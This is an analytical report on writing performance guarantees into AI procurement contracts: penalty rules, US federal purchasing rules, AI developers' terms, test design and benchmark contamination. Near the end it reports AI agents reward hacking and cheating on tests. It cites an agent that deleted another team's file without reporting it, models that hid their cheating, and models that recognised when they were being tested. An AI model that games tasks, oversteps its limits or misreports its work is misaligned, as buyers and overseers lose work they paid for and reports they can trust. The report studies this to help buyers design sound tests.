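The agency ends up paying $540,000 either way, but only the damages clause is clearly subject to the penalty rule. Under the price schedule, however, the agency can't terminate over a result of 92% or claim for any other loss the errors cause, because the supplier has done what it promised.

Relabelling a penalty as a price won't work, though, because judges look at the substance of a term. The Supreme Court warned that a disguised punishment would still be a penalty. A schedule that paid $600,000 at 95% and $100,000 at 94% would invite that challenge unless the agency could show why one point mattered so much. Judges can also disagree about where the line is. Norton Rose Fulbright note that those in *Cavendish* were split over another clause, which forced Mr Makdessi to sell his remaining shares cheaply. In Australia, since a 2012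 decision about bank charges, the penalty rule can apply even without a breach. An agency that uses a price schedule should therefore base the steps on what accuracy is worth to it, which takes nearly the same work as setting a damages rate.

### Buying for the US government

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, is stricter than the general law. Under FAR 11.501, an agency may use liquidated damages only if timely delivery is so important that the agency can reasonably expect harm from delay. The rate must be a reasonable forecast of the harm from late delivery or "untimely performance". Liquidated damages under the rule are not "negative performance incentives", meaning pay cuts meant to motivate the contractor. The rule has no equivalent of the urea plant's charge for missing output.

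The government is rewriting the whole FAR, but the interim text in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* only moves this rule to 11.401 and keeps the same conditions. Virtually all agencies have adopted the interim text by issuing their own notices, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Commerce Department's notice (2025) took effect in January 2026. The permanent rules are being proposed in batches. The two batches from June and September 2026 left out Part 11, and Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) expected the last by the end of the year. Some of the proposals go further than the interim text, so the rule could still change.

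Delay damages can compensate an agency for some poor quality if they run until the system passes its test at the minimum level. The term "untimely performance" might also cover a system that takes three days to sort mail due the same afternoon. Neither approach compensates the agency if the system passes at 92% when the supplier promised 95%.

The agency has its ordinary remedies for that. Under the FAR's standard terms for commercial purchases, it can refuse work that doesn't meet the contract, have the supplier redo it at no extra charge or, if that isn't possible, accept it for a lower price. But the reduction isn't fixed in advance, so the two sides have to argue over an amount that agreed damages would have settled. The agency should also test the system before accepting it, because by accepting it the agency normally acknowledges that the work meets the contract.

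In *Red Bobtail*, the US military itself fixed the payment reductions in its contract with a company that carried fuel and cargo for it in Afghanistan. Each trip had three deadlines, and the contract generally cut the payment by 25% for each one missed, with a smaller cut if the Afghan security escort alone had caused the delay. Two deliveries arrived a day late, and the military deducted $798.22. It told the board that the cuts were a negative incentive and were not meant to compensate it for any loss.

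That admission ruled out liquidated damages. The incentive argument also failed, because the military hadn't set the contract up as an incentive contract and couldn't explain how a 25% cut for a single late trip related to the contract's standard of at least 90% of deliveries on time. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals held that the deductions were an unenforceable penalty. The decision came from an expedited small-claims procedure and sets no precedent, and the judge left open whether better arguments might have made the clause enforceable.

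An agency that deducts money for poor accuracy could easily end up in the same position. Calling the deduction compensation conflicts with the rule that liquidated damages are for lateness, and calling it an incentive means the agency has to follow the rules for incentives.

Those rules are fairly encouraging for AI. Agencies should consider both positive and negative incentives for services when the task is objectively measurable and quality is critical. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.4*, the fee rises when results beat a target and falls when they miss it, but these changes don't apply to minimum requirements. An accuracy target of 95% with a minimum of 90% fits this well. *Postscript* (Edwards, 2024), a commentary on *Red Bobtail*, describes a precedent in military communications satellites. The maker of one series owes money if a satellite underperforms in its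 first ten years, and can earn some of it back over the next four.

A cost-plus contract with an incentive fee would be harder to use because a recent executive order makes fixed prices the default. The National Law Review reports that larger contracts of other kinds now need written justification and the agency head's approval.

Edwards proposes a scale of prices within a fixed-price contract. The agency would pay a low price for barely acceptable work and more for each improvement. In the letter-sorting example, it would pay $500,000 at 90% and another $20,000 for each further point, up to $600,000 at 95%. The supplier would receive the same amount as under the schedule of reductions, but the agency would never deduct anything from an invoice. Edwards thinks any deduction for poor performance may be open to challenge.

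A judge who looks at substance over form might not see much difference between a deduction and a missed increase. The scale's main advantage may be that the agency has to decide beforehand what each level of accuracy is worth to it. The military had no such valuation to explain its 25%.

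## What AI suppliers promise today

AI suppliers' standard terms rarely let an agency pay more for 95% accuracy than for 90%. The companies that develop the leading models often commit to keeping their services running most of the time, but leave customers to check whether the answers are right.

How much this matters depends on what errors cost. Suppose a benefits agency pays $2 million for a three-year system that sorts 1,000,000 documents a year. It wants a guarantee of 95% accuracy, would reject a system below 90%, and spends $4 correcting each error. Each percentage point below 95% then costs the agency $40,000 a year. If the system reaches only 90%, the shortfall costs $200,000 a year, or $600,000 over the contract.

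### Developers' standard terms

Anthropic provides the answers of its Claude models to business customers "as is" under its *Commercial Terms of Service*. It doesn't warrant that the answers are accurate or complete, or that the service is fit for any particular purpose. The customer must decide whether the answers suit its task and whether a person should review them, and must warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

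OpenAI promised slightly more in its services agreement of May 2025, which warrants that the services will materially conform to their documentation. This warranty would help the benefits agency little, because a general model's documentation is unlikely to cover how well the model sorts benefit claims. OpenAI did not promise that the answers would be accurate or that it would correct defects. *Guide to AI procurement* (2025), by the Australian law firm Allens, finds that suppliers often refuse even to warrant that a system matches its documentation, because the models keep changing.

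Both developers limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, while a plant contractor often accepts a total cap of 100% of the contract price. A developer that has promised no accuracy owes nothing for a wrong answer, whatever the cap. The developer's cap also starts near zero, like the one in PTT's software contract, because it depends on what the customer has already paid.

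Suppose the agency's supplier pays a developer $48,000 a year for the model, and the model's mistakes keep the system at 90%. If the supplier has guaranteed 95%, it could owe the agency $200,000 for the year but recover at most $48,000 from the developer, and only by showing that the developer broke some other promise.

PTT recovered most of its money because the cap on Triple Point's liability did not apply to ordinary negligence. An OpenAI customer would have to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct to avoid the cap, and Anthropic applies its cap to negligence claims too. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service, which a plant contractor would normally owe after termination.

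Both companies do accept liability above the cap if someone sues a customer because the service infringes intellectual property. Each company chose its model's training data, so it can judge this risk better than its customers can. It knows much less about an agency's documents and instructions, which affect how accurately the model sorts those documents.

A supplier can't rely on these terms staying the same for three years, either. Anthropic may change them, or end the agreement for any reason, on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave customers five business days to decide whether to leave after learning that an update would materially reduce what the service could do. OpenAI replaced that agreement with one that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. An automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*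 gives the same 12-month cap.

### Uptime and speed

Some developers promise to compensate customers for downtime. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, commits the company to 99.5% monthly uptime for most Gemini models and 95% for some that it offers for a shorter period. If uptime falls below 99.5%, the customer gets 10% of the month's bill as a credit towards future use. The credit rises to 25% if uptime falls below 99% and 50% if it falls below 95%.

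These credits are much like liquidated damages, but they are small. If the model fails for eight hours in a 30-day month, uptime falls to 98.9%, and a supplier with a $4,000 bill gets a $1,000 credit. The supplier has to ask for the credit within 30 days and send log files that show the failure, and it has no other remedy for the missed target.

Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests end in a server error for at least five minutes in a row, so wrong answers don't count. A model that replied to every request but put every document in the wrong category would have 100% uptime. If the agency's system sorted 90% of documents correctly instead of 95% for a month, the extra errors would cost the agency about $16,700, and the supplier would get no credit from Google.

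Large customers can buy somewhat firmer commitments. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime and a minimum speed to customers that reserve capacity. For GPT-5.5, the minimum is 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second, 99% of the time. Each reservation is for one fixed version of the model, which helps a supplier that has tested that version and wants to guarantee its results. But a reservation can be as short as 30 days, so it may not protect a three-year guarantee.

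Newer models tend to carry weaker commitments. Google's speed targets cover only three models in its older Gemini 2.5 family. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, customers who pay extra for faster answers get no speed guarantee on GPT-6 Astra, while some who use GPT-5.6 or earlier may get credits for slow service. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes a priority service with a target of 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells it and doesn't support it on its recent models. Anthropic's standard service comes with only "best-effort availability". Plant contractors are similarly reluctant to guarantee a process that hasn't run elsewhere, although AI developers may also promise less because they are short of computing capacity.

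Developers may have good reason to be cautious about promising even uptime. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Anthropic's developer service at around 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or about 20 hours of disruption. Under Google's terms, a supplier with that availability would owe a 10% credit. Amazon resells access to several developers' models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* commits it only to "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet its uptime figures, but provides credits when it misses them.

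Uptime suits this sort of promise because the developer controls it and the developer's servers record every outage, but they don't record whether the AI system put a document in the right category.

### What large customers negotiate

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for better terms, but there is little good data on how often it gets them. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, compared 586 contracts drafted by vendors with 101 drafted by customers and 90 that the two sides had negotiated. Only 21% of the vendors' drafts gave a warranty without exceptions, though others gave one with exceptions. These figures are at best a rough guide to AI contracts, because the sample wasn't limited to them and a warranty can cover many things besides accuracy.

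In *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, Shelkey (2026) reports that more contracts now include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and a duty to remedy shortfalls. Shelkey, who leads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the change is slow and that vendors resist some of these terms. The change is clearest where AI does critical work for a large company. A small agency that buys a subscription probably can't expect the same terms.

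By September 2026 the market hadn't settled on one approach, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*. Broad disclaimers remained common for standard products but met more resistance where a vendor used AI to do contracted work, such as writing software or a report. The firm proposes a compromise in which the vendor is responsible for meeting the specification and the acceptance criteria, and the customer for its own data, its instructions and its use of the result.

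If a vendor's AI writes a software module with a security flaw, for example, the vendor is liable just as if a programmer had made the mistake. The customer bears the risk if it changes the code without retesting it. A vendor that builds a financial model must meet the specification, but isn't liable for decisions the customer makes after feeding the model bad data.

This is close to the way a plant contract treats feedstock, but the compensation is different. Morgan Lewis suggests the vendor first correct or redo the work, and then owe damages up to the contract's general cap. The customer would have to prove its loss, because the firm doesn't propose a rate for each unit of shortfall. The benefits agency might prefer such a rate, because redoing last month's sorting is of little use once clerks have corrected the errors by hand.

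### A buyers' draft with the numbers left blank

The most detailed set of buyer-friendly terms comes from the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade body, in its *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (July 2026). Bridge, Costales and colleagues drafted the clauses for customers to use in negotiations. Most of the drafters work for companies that buy AI, including Caterpillar and Capital One. The toolkit puts the performance warranty in a section titled "Possible Future Issues".

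Under that warranty, the supplier promises that the system's answers will be "materially accurate" and will meet accuracy targets for named tasks. The supplier also promises maximum rates for invented or unsupported claims and for refusals to do permitted work. Without a limit on refusals, a system could raise its accuracy by declining every difficult document. The warranty leaves each of these figures blank for the parties to fill in.

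The toolkit also covers changes to the model, an issue that barely arises in a plant contract. The customer may keep using a version for at least 12 months after its release, and the supplier must then give 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. If a planned change is likely to materially worsen performance, the customer can refuse it or end the affected part of the contract without penalty. A supplier that builds on another company's model could promise this only if that company agreed to keep the old version running.

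The remedies are less generous than the warranty. The customer gets credits of 10%, 25% or 50% of the monthly fee for downtime, much as it would from Google. It gets no credit for poor accuracy, but if the supplier misses the target in two measurement periods in a row, the customer can end the contract and get a refund for the unused part of the term.

Suppose the benefits agency pays a year's fee of about $667,000 in advance, measures accuracy each month, and finds that the system sorts 92% correctly in each of the first two months. The agency could leave with a refund of about $556,000 for the remaining ten months. It could also claim the roughly $20,000 it had spent correcting errors beyond those the guarantee allowed, because Bridge and colleagues let the customer seek other remedies for repeated failures, but it would have to prove the loss. A system that alternated between 92% one month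 and 95% the next would never give the agency the right to leave.

The right to leave is still valuable, especially early on, when the agency may persuade the supplier to fix the system by threatening to take the work elsewhere. It loses value as the agency connects the system to its records and moves its clerks to other work. Replacing the system may then cost more than the errors do, so a supplier that expects to keep the contract anyway has little reason to improve a system at 92%.

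The toolkit also leaves most of the measurement for later, because the schedule that should define the tasks, test documents and scoring method is only a placeholder. The parties settle disagreements about results using the supplier's own data and whatever method the schedule contains. The customer has a right of reasonable access to that data, but a plant buyer would be unlikely to accept a tonnage figure from the contractor's meter without installing a calibrated meter to check it.

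### Why suppliers refuse and what buyers answer

Suppliers' most common argument against a performance guarantee is that they don't control what the customer does. A customer may upload illegible scans, write confusing instructions or act on an answer without doing the review it agreed to. This justifies limiting a guarantee, but not refusing to give one. Plant contractors handle the same problem with a feedstock specification. Bridge and colleagues similarly advise buyers to ask for accuracy targets only on named tasks where the parties can measure the result.

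The supplier's other main objection is that the fee is small compared with the possible loss. An agency might pay well under a dollar to have a document sorted, but a single mistake could cost a claimant far more. Morgan Lewis reports that vendors object particularly to open-ended liability for losses that appear long after delivery. Buyers can reply that agreed damages aren't open-ended. If the supplier owed $120,000 for each missing point over the three years, a system at 90% would cost it $600,000. That is 30% of the price, above the 20% that plant contractors often accept for performance damages. The supplier could negotiate a lower cap, charge for the risk or try to insure part of it.

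Suppliers also point out that AI is probabilistic, so no one can promise that a given answer will be right. Bridge and colleagues accept this but reply that the promise is statistical. A supplier that guarantees 95% accuracy on a million answers a year has already allowed for 50,000 errors. The objection has more force for rare and serious errors, since average accuracy is of little use in predicting whether the system will misfile a particular eviction appeal.

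Another objection is that the two sides may dispute how to measure accuracy. Buyers answer that the contract should set out the method in detail. The empty schedule in their own toolkit suggests that this is harder than it sounds, and Shelkey agrees that accuracy thresholds take a lot of time to create. The work could easily cost more than the guarantee is worth for a $10,000 subscription, though probably not for a $2 million contract.

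Suppliers that use another company's model have a stronger reason to refuse performance warranties, because the model developer's standard terms leave the supplier with the risk. A buyer should expect to pay a supplier for taking on that risk, and should be suspicious of a supplier that guarantees high performance at no extra cost.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns public purchasers that unrealistic expectations about accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Allens suggests asking whether the buyer wants a system or an outcome. A supplier that runs a managed service for one customer can reasonably give more assurance than one that sells the same tool to everybody.

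### What public buyers ask for

Governments could use their size to get better terms, but their model clauses focus on information and control. The draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from the US General Services Administration (GSA), sets no level of performance, but it would give the government an unusually strong right to test. Agencies could run their own automated benchmarks on the working system at any time, and the contractor would have to provide the tools. The government could keep the questions and methods secret.

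Secret questions keep a supplier from tuning its system to pass the test, but the contractor also doesn't know what result it needs. An agency could suspend use until the contractor "satisfactorily addressed" a performance problem, but the clause sets no figure for when a problem exists or has been solved. Without one, a contractor could hardly price the risk, and neither side could calculate damages from the result.

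The draft makes the contractor pay for poor results in only one case. The contractor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs if an agency terminated the contract because the system breached the "Unbiased AI Principles", which require truthful and politically neutral answers. The contractor has to make only "commercial efforts" to comply with these principles. A misfiled benefits form is unlikely to count as an untruthful answer, so the agency with a system at 90% would probably get nothing under this provision.

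Other parts of the clause would help an agency enforce a guarantee written elsewhere in the contract. The contractor would be responsible for the model developer's compliance with the clause, and the clause would override the developer's commercial terms where they conflict. Before replacing a model, the contractor would have to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. The agency could use that trial to repeat its accuracy test. The contractor would also have seven days to report any change it found that materially reduced the performance or truthfulness of the results.

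The European Union has also published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, and updated them in 2025. For high-risk systems, the parties use an annex to describe the accuracy level and how they measure it. The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer that wants a test result to have financial consequences has to write those terms itself.

Local governments have their own templates. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly American public agencies led by the city of San José, offers a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet on which vendors describe their system and its performance. An agency can use the fact sheet to compare bidders. However, a vendor that reports 95% accuracy in an earlier test hasn't promised 95% on the agency's documents. The agency could turn the figure into a promise by adding it to the contract along with a test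 and a remedy.

### Paying by result

Some suppliers already tie their income to results. In 2025, Intercom charged $0.99 for each customer service query that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. A query counted as resolved if the customer confirmed it or left without asking for more help, so Intercom could also earn the fee when a customer had given up.

Payment by result spares the buyer from paying for failures but doesn't compensate it for the harm they cause. At $2 million for 3,000,000 documents, the benefits agency pays about $0.67 a document. If it paid only for correctly sorted ones, each error would save it $0.67 but cost it $4 to correct. If accuracy were 90% rather than 95%, the supplier would lose about $33,000 a year, and the agency would spend an extra $200,000 a year on corrections. Payment by result works better when a failure costs the buyer little more than the fee, as when a person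 answers a query that the AI couldn't.

Intercom has also advertised a money-back guarantee of up to $1 million. A refund is more like a buyer rejecting a plant than a supplier paying for a shortfall, because the buyer usually gives up the service in return. It is most useful early in a contract, before the buyer depends on the system, but the buyer has also paid the least by then. If the agency paid quarterly and left after three months, it would get back about $167,000.

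The AI promise closest to a plant guarantee may be in gunshot detection. SoundThinking sells police departments ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones, software and human reviewers to locate gunfire. New York City's contract set a performance standard of 90%. In an audit published in 2024, the city's comptroller found that the system had largely met this standard, but that police could confirm a shooting for only 13% of the alerts they answered in June 2023. The standard did not measure how often police could confirm a shooting. An unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false, since people who fire guns tend to leave before the police arrive.

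A plant's guaranteed output comes from an engineer's design. By contrast, a SoundThinking employee testified in a 2017 trial that the company's sales and marketing department had come up with the figure in an earlier version of its guarantee. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier what tests support its figure and whose data they used.

### Compared with a plant contract

Even the toolkit that lawyers drafted for buyers doesn't include a payment for each percentage point by which a system falls short of its promised accuracy. That kind of payment is the part of a plant contract that would help the benefits agency most.

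| Term | EPC contract | Developers' standard terms | Toolkit by Bridge and colleagues | Draft clause by GSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed level | Output and efficiency | Uptime and sometimes speed, but not accuracy | Accuracy, with the figure left blank | None |
| Minimum level | Often 95% of guaranteed output | None | None | None |
| Test | Agreed method and calibrated instruments | Server records of failures | Schedule not yet written, with disputes settled by the supplier's data | Government's own benchmarks, at any time |
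| Remedy for poor results | Repair, or an agreed sum per unit of shortfall | Credits for downtime or slow service only | Exit and refund after two misses in a row, plus any loss the buyer proves | Suspension of use, and decommissioning costs in one case |
| Cap | Often 20% of the price for performance damages and 100% in total | Fees for the previous 12 months | Left to the rest of the contract | None stated |

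## Writing a measurable guarantee for an AI system

Bridge and colleagues' toolkit has a schedule for defining the test documents and the scoring, but they left it blank. Engineers have had to work out the same details for urea plants, and most of their solutions have fairly close counterparts in AI.

### From plant tests to AI tests

| In a plant test | For an AI system | For the benefits agency |
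|---|---|---|
| Feedstock specification | Reference inputs, meaning the kinds and proportions of inputs for which the guarantee holds | 60% forms, 30% typed letters and 10% handwritten letters |
| Correction to standard weather | A fixed configuration and level of human review | One model version, one set of instructions, and staff who check 10% of documents |
| Steady running within the manufacturers' limits | The speed and spending of ordinary service | A result within an hour, and at most 5 cents a document for the model |
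| Functional and emissions tests | Safety and legal requirements that the system passes or fails | No power to close a claim, and similar accuracy in English and Spanish |
| Output test | Accuracy test | 95% guaranteed, 90% minimum |

An accuracy figure means little without reference inputs. Suppose the agency's system sorts 98% of forms correctly, 94% of typed letters and 80% of handwritten ones. With the proportions in the table, it gets 95% right overall. If the agency withdraws a popular form and claimants write by hand instead, the mix might become 40% forms, 30% typed letters and 30% handwritten ones. Accuracy then drops to 91.4%, although the software hasn't changed. At $4 each, the extra errors cost the agency $144,000 a year.

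The parties can correct for this much as engineers correct a turbine's output for a cold day. They measure the accuracy on each kind of document (a₁, a₂ and a₃) and weight it by the share written in the contract (w₁, w₂ and w₃):

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

The corrected result is still 95%, so the supplier owes nothing and the agency bears the cost of its decision about the form. The correction works only for the kinds of document the parties listed. A completely new form should stay outside the guarantee until they agree on a weight for it.

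Somebody also has to notice when the mail has changed. *MLGuard* (Wong, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) proposes software, not yet tested at the time, that compares a model's live inputs with its training data and logs a warning if the estimated probability that they differ reaches, say, 95%. Such a warning could prompt the agency to check whether its mail has changed, but a probability is a weak basis for deciding who owes money.

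Suppliers can also abuse exclusions. Suppose a system sorts 93% of the test documents correctly, and the supplier can then discard 2% of all the test documents as illegible. The supplier will pick ones that the system got wrong, which raises the score to 94.9%. Someone who hasn't seen the system's answers should therefore decide which documents to leave out.

The configuration is easier to handle than the weather because the supplier controls it. The parties can write down the model version, the instructions and the amount of human review, and use the same settings in the test as in normal service. Human review needs the most care because the supplier could do more of it during the test than afterwards. Suppose the software alone sorts 90% of documents correctly, and the supplier's staff check the 10% with the lowest confidence scores. If that 10% contains half the errors and the staff correct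 them all, accuracy reaches 95%. If the staff checked 30% during the test, they might correct 80% of the errors and reach 98%, but the supplier would have little reason to keep paying for three times the labour afterwards.

An AI system can also use more computation in a test than it will in service, for example by putting each document through the model ten times and taking the most common answer. Published scores often come from such settings. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a coding benchmark, tested each model at every available level of effort and reported the best-scoring level. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but a buyer gets whatever level its supplier pays for. If the agency's supplier expects to spend $48,000 a year on the model, or 4.8 cents a document, limiting the test to 5 cents a document keeps the result realistic.

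Bridge and colleagues suggest setting two limits on response time, one for the median and one that 95% of responses must meet. Allens adds that the limits should apply under normal operating conditions. A system that answers quickly on a quiet Sunday may be slow the morning after a public holiday, when the agency has a backlog of mail.

Some requirements should be like a plant's emissions limits, which the contractor must meet and can't pay damages to get out of. The law firm Wiggin (2025) prefers thresholds to one-off pass-or-fail tests, because an AI system may give different answers to the same input. But a contract can still make meeting a threshold a pass-or-fail requirement. For example, the agency could require accuracy on Spanish documents to be no more than three points below accuracy on English ones, which is the kind of tolerance between groups that Wiggin has in mind.

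No test can prove a promise that the system will never do something, so the agency should, where possible, turn such a promise into a limit on what the software can do. For example, an inspector can confirm that the system has no permission to close a claim, much as an engineer checks a safety valve.

### The benefits agency's guarantee

The agency sends each document to one of 20 teams. An error costs it $4 on average because a clerk has to read the document, work out where it belongs and send it on. The guarantee might read as follows:

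1. The system will put each document in one of the 20 categories in Schedule 1 or pass it to a clerk. It may pass on up to 3% of documents, which do not count towards the score.
2. The system will sort at least 95% of the test documents correctly. Below 90%, the agency may reject it.
3. The agency will pick the test documents at random from the previous month's mail. Forms will count for 60% of the score, typed letters for 30% and handwritten letters for 10%.
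4. A document counts as an error if the system puts it in the wrong category, takes more than an hour, or passes it to a clerk after using up the 3% allowance.
5. If a document fits several categories, the correct one is the category with the earliest legal deadline.
6. Two clerks will sort each test document separately, without seeing the system's answer. If they disagree, an examiner whom both parties have named will decide.
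7. The supplier will use the model version, instructions, staffing and spending limit in Schedule 2, both in the test and in normal service.
8. Whatever its overall score, the system fails if it sorts fewer than 99% of eviction appeals correctly, if its accuracy in Spanish is more than three points below its accuracy in English, or if it is able to close a claim.

Several of these clauses define which errors count. Bridge and colleagues distinguish accuracy in facts, task completion, format and classification. The agency's system only classifies, so its guarantee needs to cover only classification accuracy. A guarantee for a system that drafted replies would need to cover the other three as well, because a correctly formatted letter can still state the wrong benefit.

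Clause 5 covers a letter that both reports a new address and appeals against a decision. Without a rule, the supplier and the agency could each defend a different answer. Clause 8 is needed because a system can have a high average accuracy and still fail badly in a small category. If eviction appeals make up 1% of the mail, a system could misfile all 10,000 of them in a year and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain only about ten eviction appeals, so the agency would have to add more to the test.

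The clerks in clause 6 measure the system's performance as meters measure a plant's, and like meters they are sometimes wrong. If their agreed answers are wrong for 2% of documents, a system that is right 95% of the time will match them only about 93% of the time. The supplier would appear to be 1.9 points short, which is worth $76,000 a year at $4 an error.

The supplier could ask the examiner to recheck every document where the system and the clerks disagree. This removes most of the problem but slightly favours the supplier, because when the system and the clerks give the same wrong answer, it still counts as correct. The examiner should therefore recheck some of the matching answers too.

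### A developer's figure and a hospital's patients

The agency could avoid much of this work by accepting the supplier's own test result. American hospitals did something similar with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, supplied the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

Epic gave the model's area under the curve as 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a 2021 paper by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, reported a score of only 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed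 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

Part of the gap came from which risk scores each side counted. When the Michigan researchers included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80. A guarantee of 0.76 that didn't mention timing might therefore have been met even though many of the warnings came too late to be useful.

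Epic disputed the study, saying a hospital needs to tune the model before using it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and started advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The model is old, but a current one could still perform well on its developer's data and poorly on a buyer's.

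### Public benchmarks as contract tests

A public benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, may be a less reliable basis for a guarantee than the published test codes that plant contracts often refer to, because a contractor can't increase its plant's urea output by studying ASME's code. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers in training may score higher without being any more useful.

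SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes a set of automated tests. Developers used the benchmark widely for about 18 months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

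One reason was contamination. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the problem, word for word for at least some tasks. The other reason was that many tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

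That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a supplier that had promised a score of 90% could hardly have reached it honestly. A model that had memorized the original fixes would have had a much better chance. OpenAI found that its own model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that the model's reasoning on one of them included details from the project's later release notes. A buyer who paid for a high score would have paid partly for answers the model had seen in training.

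OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tests were too strict, and others accepted incomplete work. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

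A three-year contract would outlast benchmarks like these. The agency's own mail is a better source of questions, because a model finished before last month can't have been trained on last month's letters. The agency should still withhold the test letters from the supplier until the day of the test, and have a few clerks try the test first to find faulty questions.

### What the guarantee leaves out

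Even a fair test on fresh mail covers only part of what the agency wants. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) explains why this matters when someone is paid to do several kinds of work and only some are easy to measure. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

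In a simple version of the model, the supplier divides its effort between measured work, t₁, and unmeasured work, t₂. Its cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and it is willing to do a certain amount without a bonus. If the buyer pays a flat fee, the supplier doesn't mind how it divides its effort and will divide it as the buyer asks. If the buyer adds a payment for t₁, the supplier earns more by moving hours from t₂ to t₁, so t₂ falls to zero.

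Suppose the agency's supplier has 1,000 hours of engineering time. Each 100 hours spent on ordinary mail saves the agency $20,000, and each 100 hours spent on unusual documents that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as court orders, saves it $50,000. An even split saves the agency $350,000. If the supplier owes damages only for errors in ordinary mail, it may spend all 1,000 hours on ordinary mail. The measured accuracy goes up, but the agency saves only $200,000.

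Holmström and Milgrom go further, concluding that a buyer that gets no value without the unmeasured work should pay a flat fee, even if it can measure the other work perfectly. This would rule out performance damages for many AI systems, but their model omits a supplier's wish to renew its contract and keep its reputation. These motives give a real supplier some reason to handle court orders properly, so it will usually shift only part of its effort from unmeasured to measured work.

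The agency can limit the shift by measuring more of what it cares about, as clause 8 does for eviction appeals, or by setting lower damages. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. The agency could pay the supplier by result for ordinary mail and have its own clerks handle court orders. This works only if the software can recognise a court order, so the parties could add that to the test.

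### Agents that cheat on the task

Software can also perform poorly on what nobody measures. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, sometimes reaches its goal through a shortcut that defeats the purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security firm Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often this happens in 25 scenarios. It found reward hacking in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

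Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

A system that can only choose one of 20 categories has little room to cheat. But an agent that the agency uses to clear a backlog of 100,000 claims could falsely close difficult ones as duplicates and report that the backlog was gone. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, the agent would do this to 800 claims, and at Gemini 4 Neon's rate, to 8,000. The rate on real claims could be quite different, but the gap between the models suggests that a buyer should ask which model the supplier uses.

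The agency should score the test by checking the claims themselves rather than relying on the agent's own report, and should keep the answer key and scoring software where the agent can't reach them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most didn't admit it. The institute has also found that models often identify tasks as possible tests, so the agency should mix test claims with live ones and make them look the same.

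### Human judgement as the standard

The sorting guarantee works because the agency can list every possible answer. It can't do that for an assistant that drafts replies to claimants, or for an agent that writes software for its claims system. Software can at least be tested automatically, but inadequate code can pass the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, judged that about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests weren't good enough to accept. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, so current ones would probably do better.

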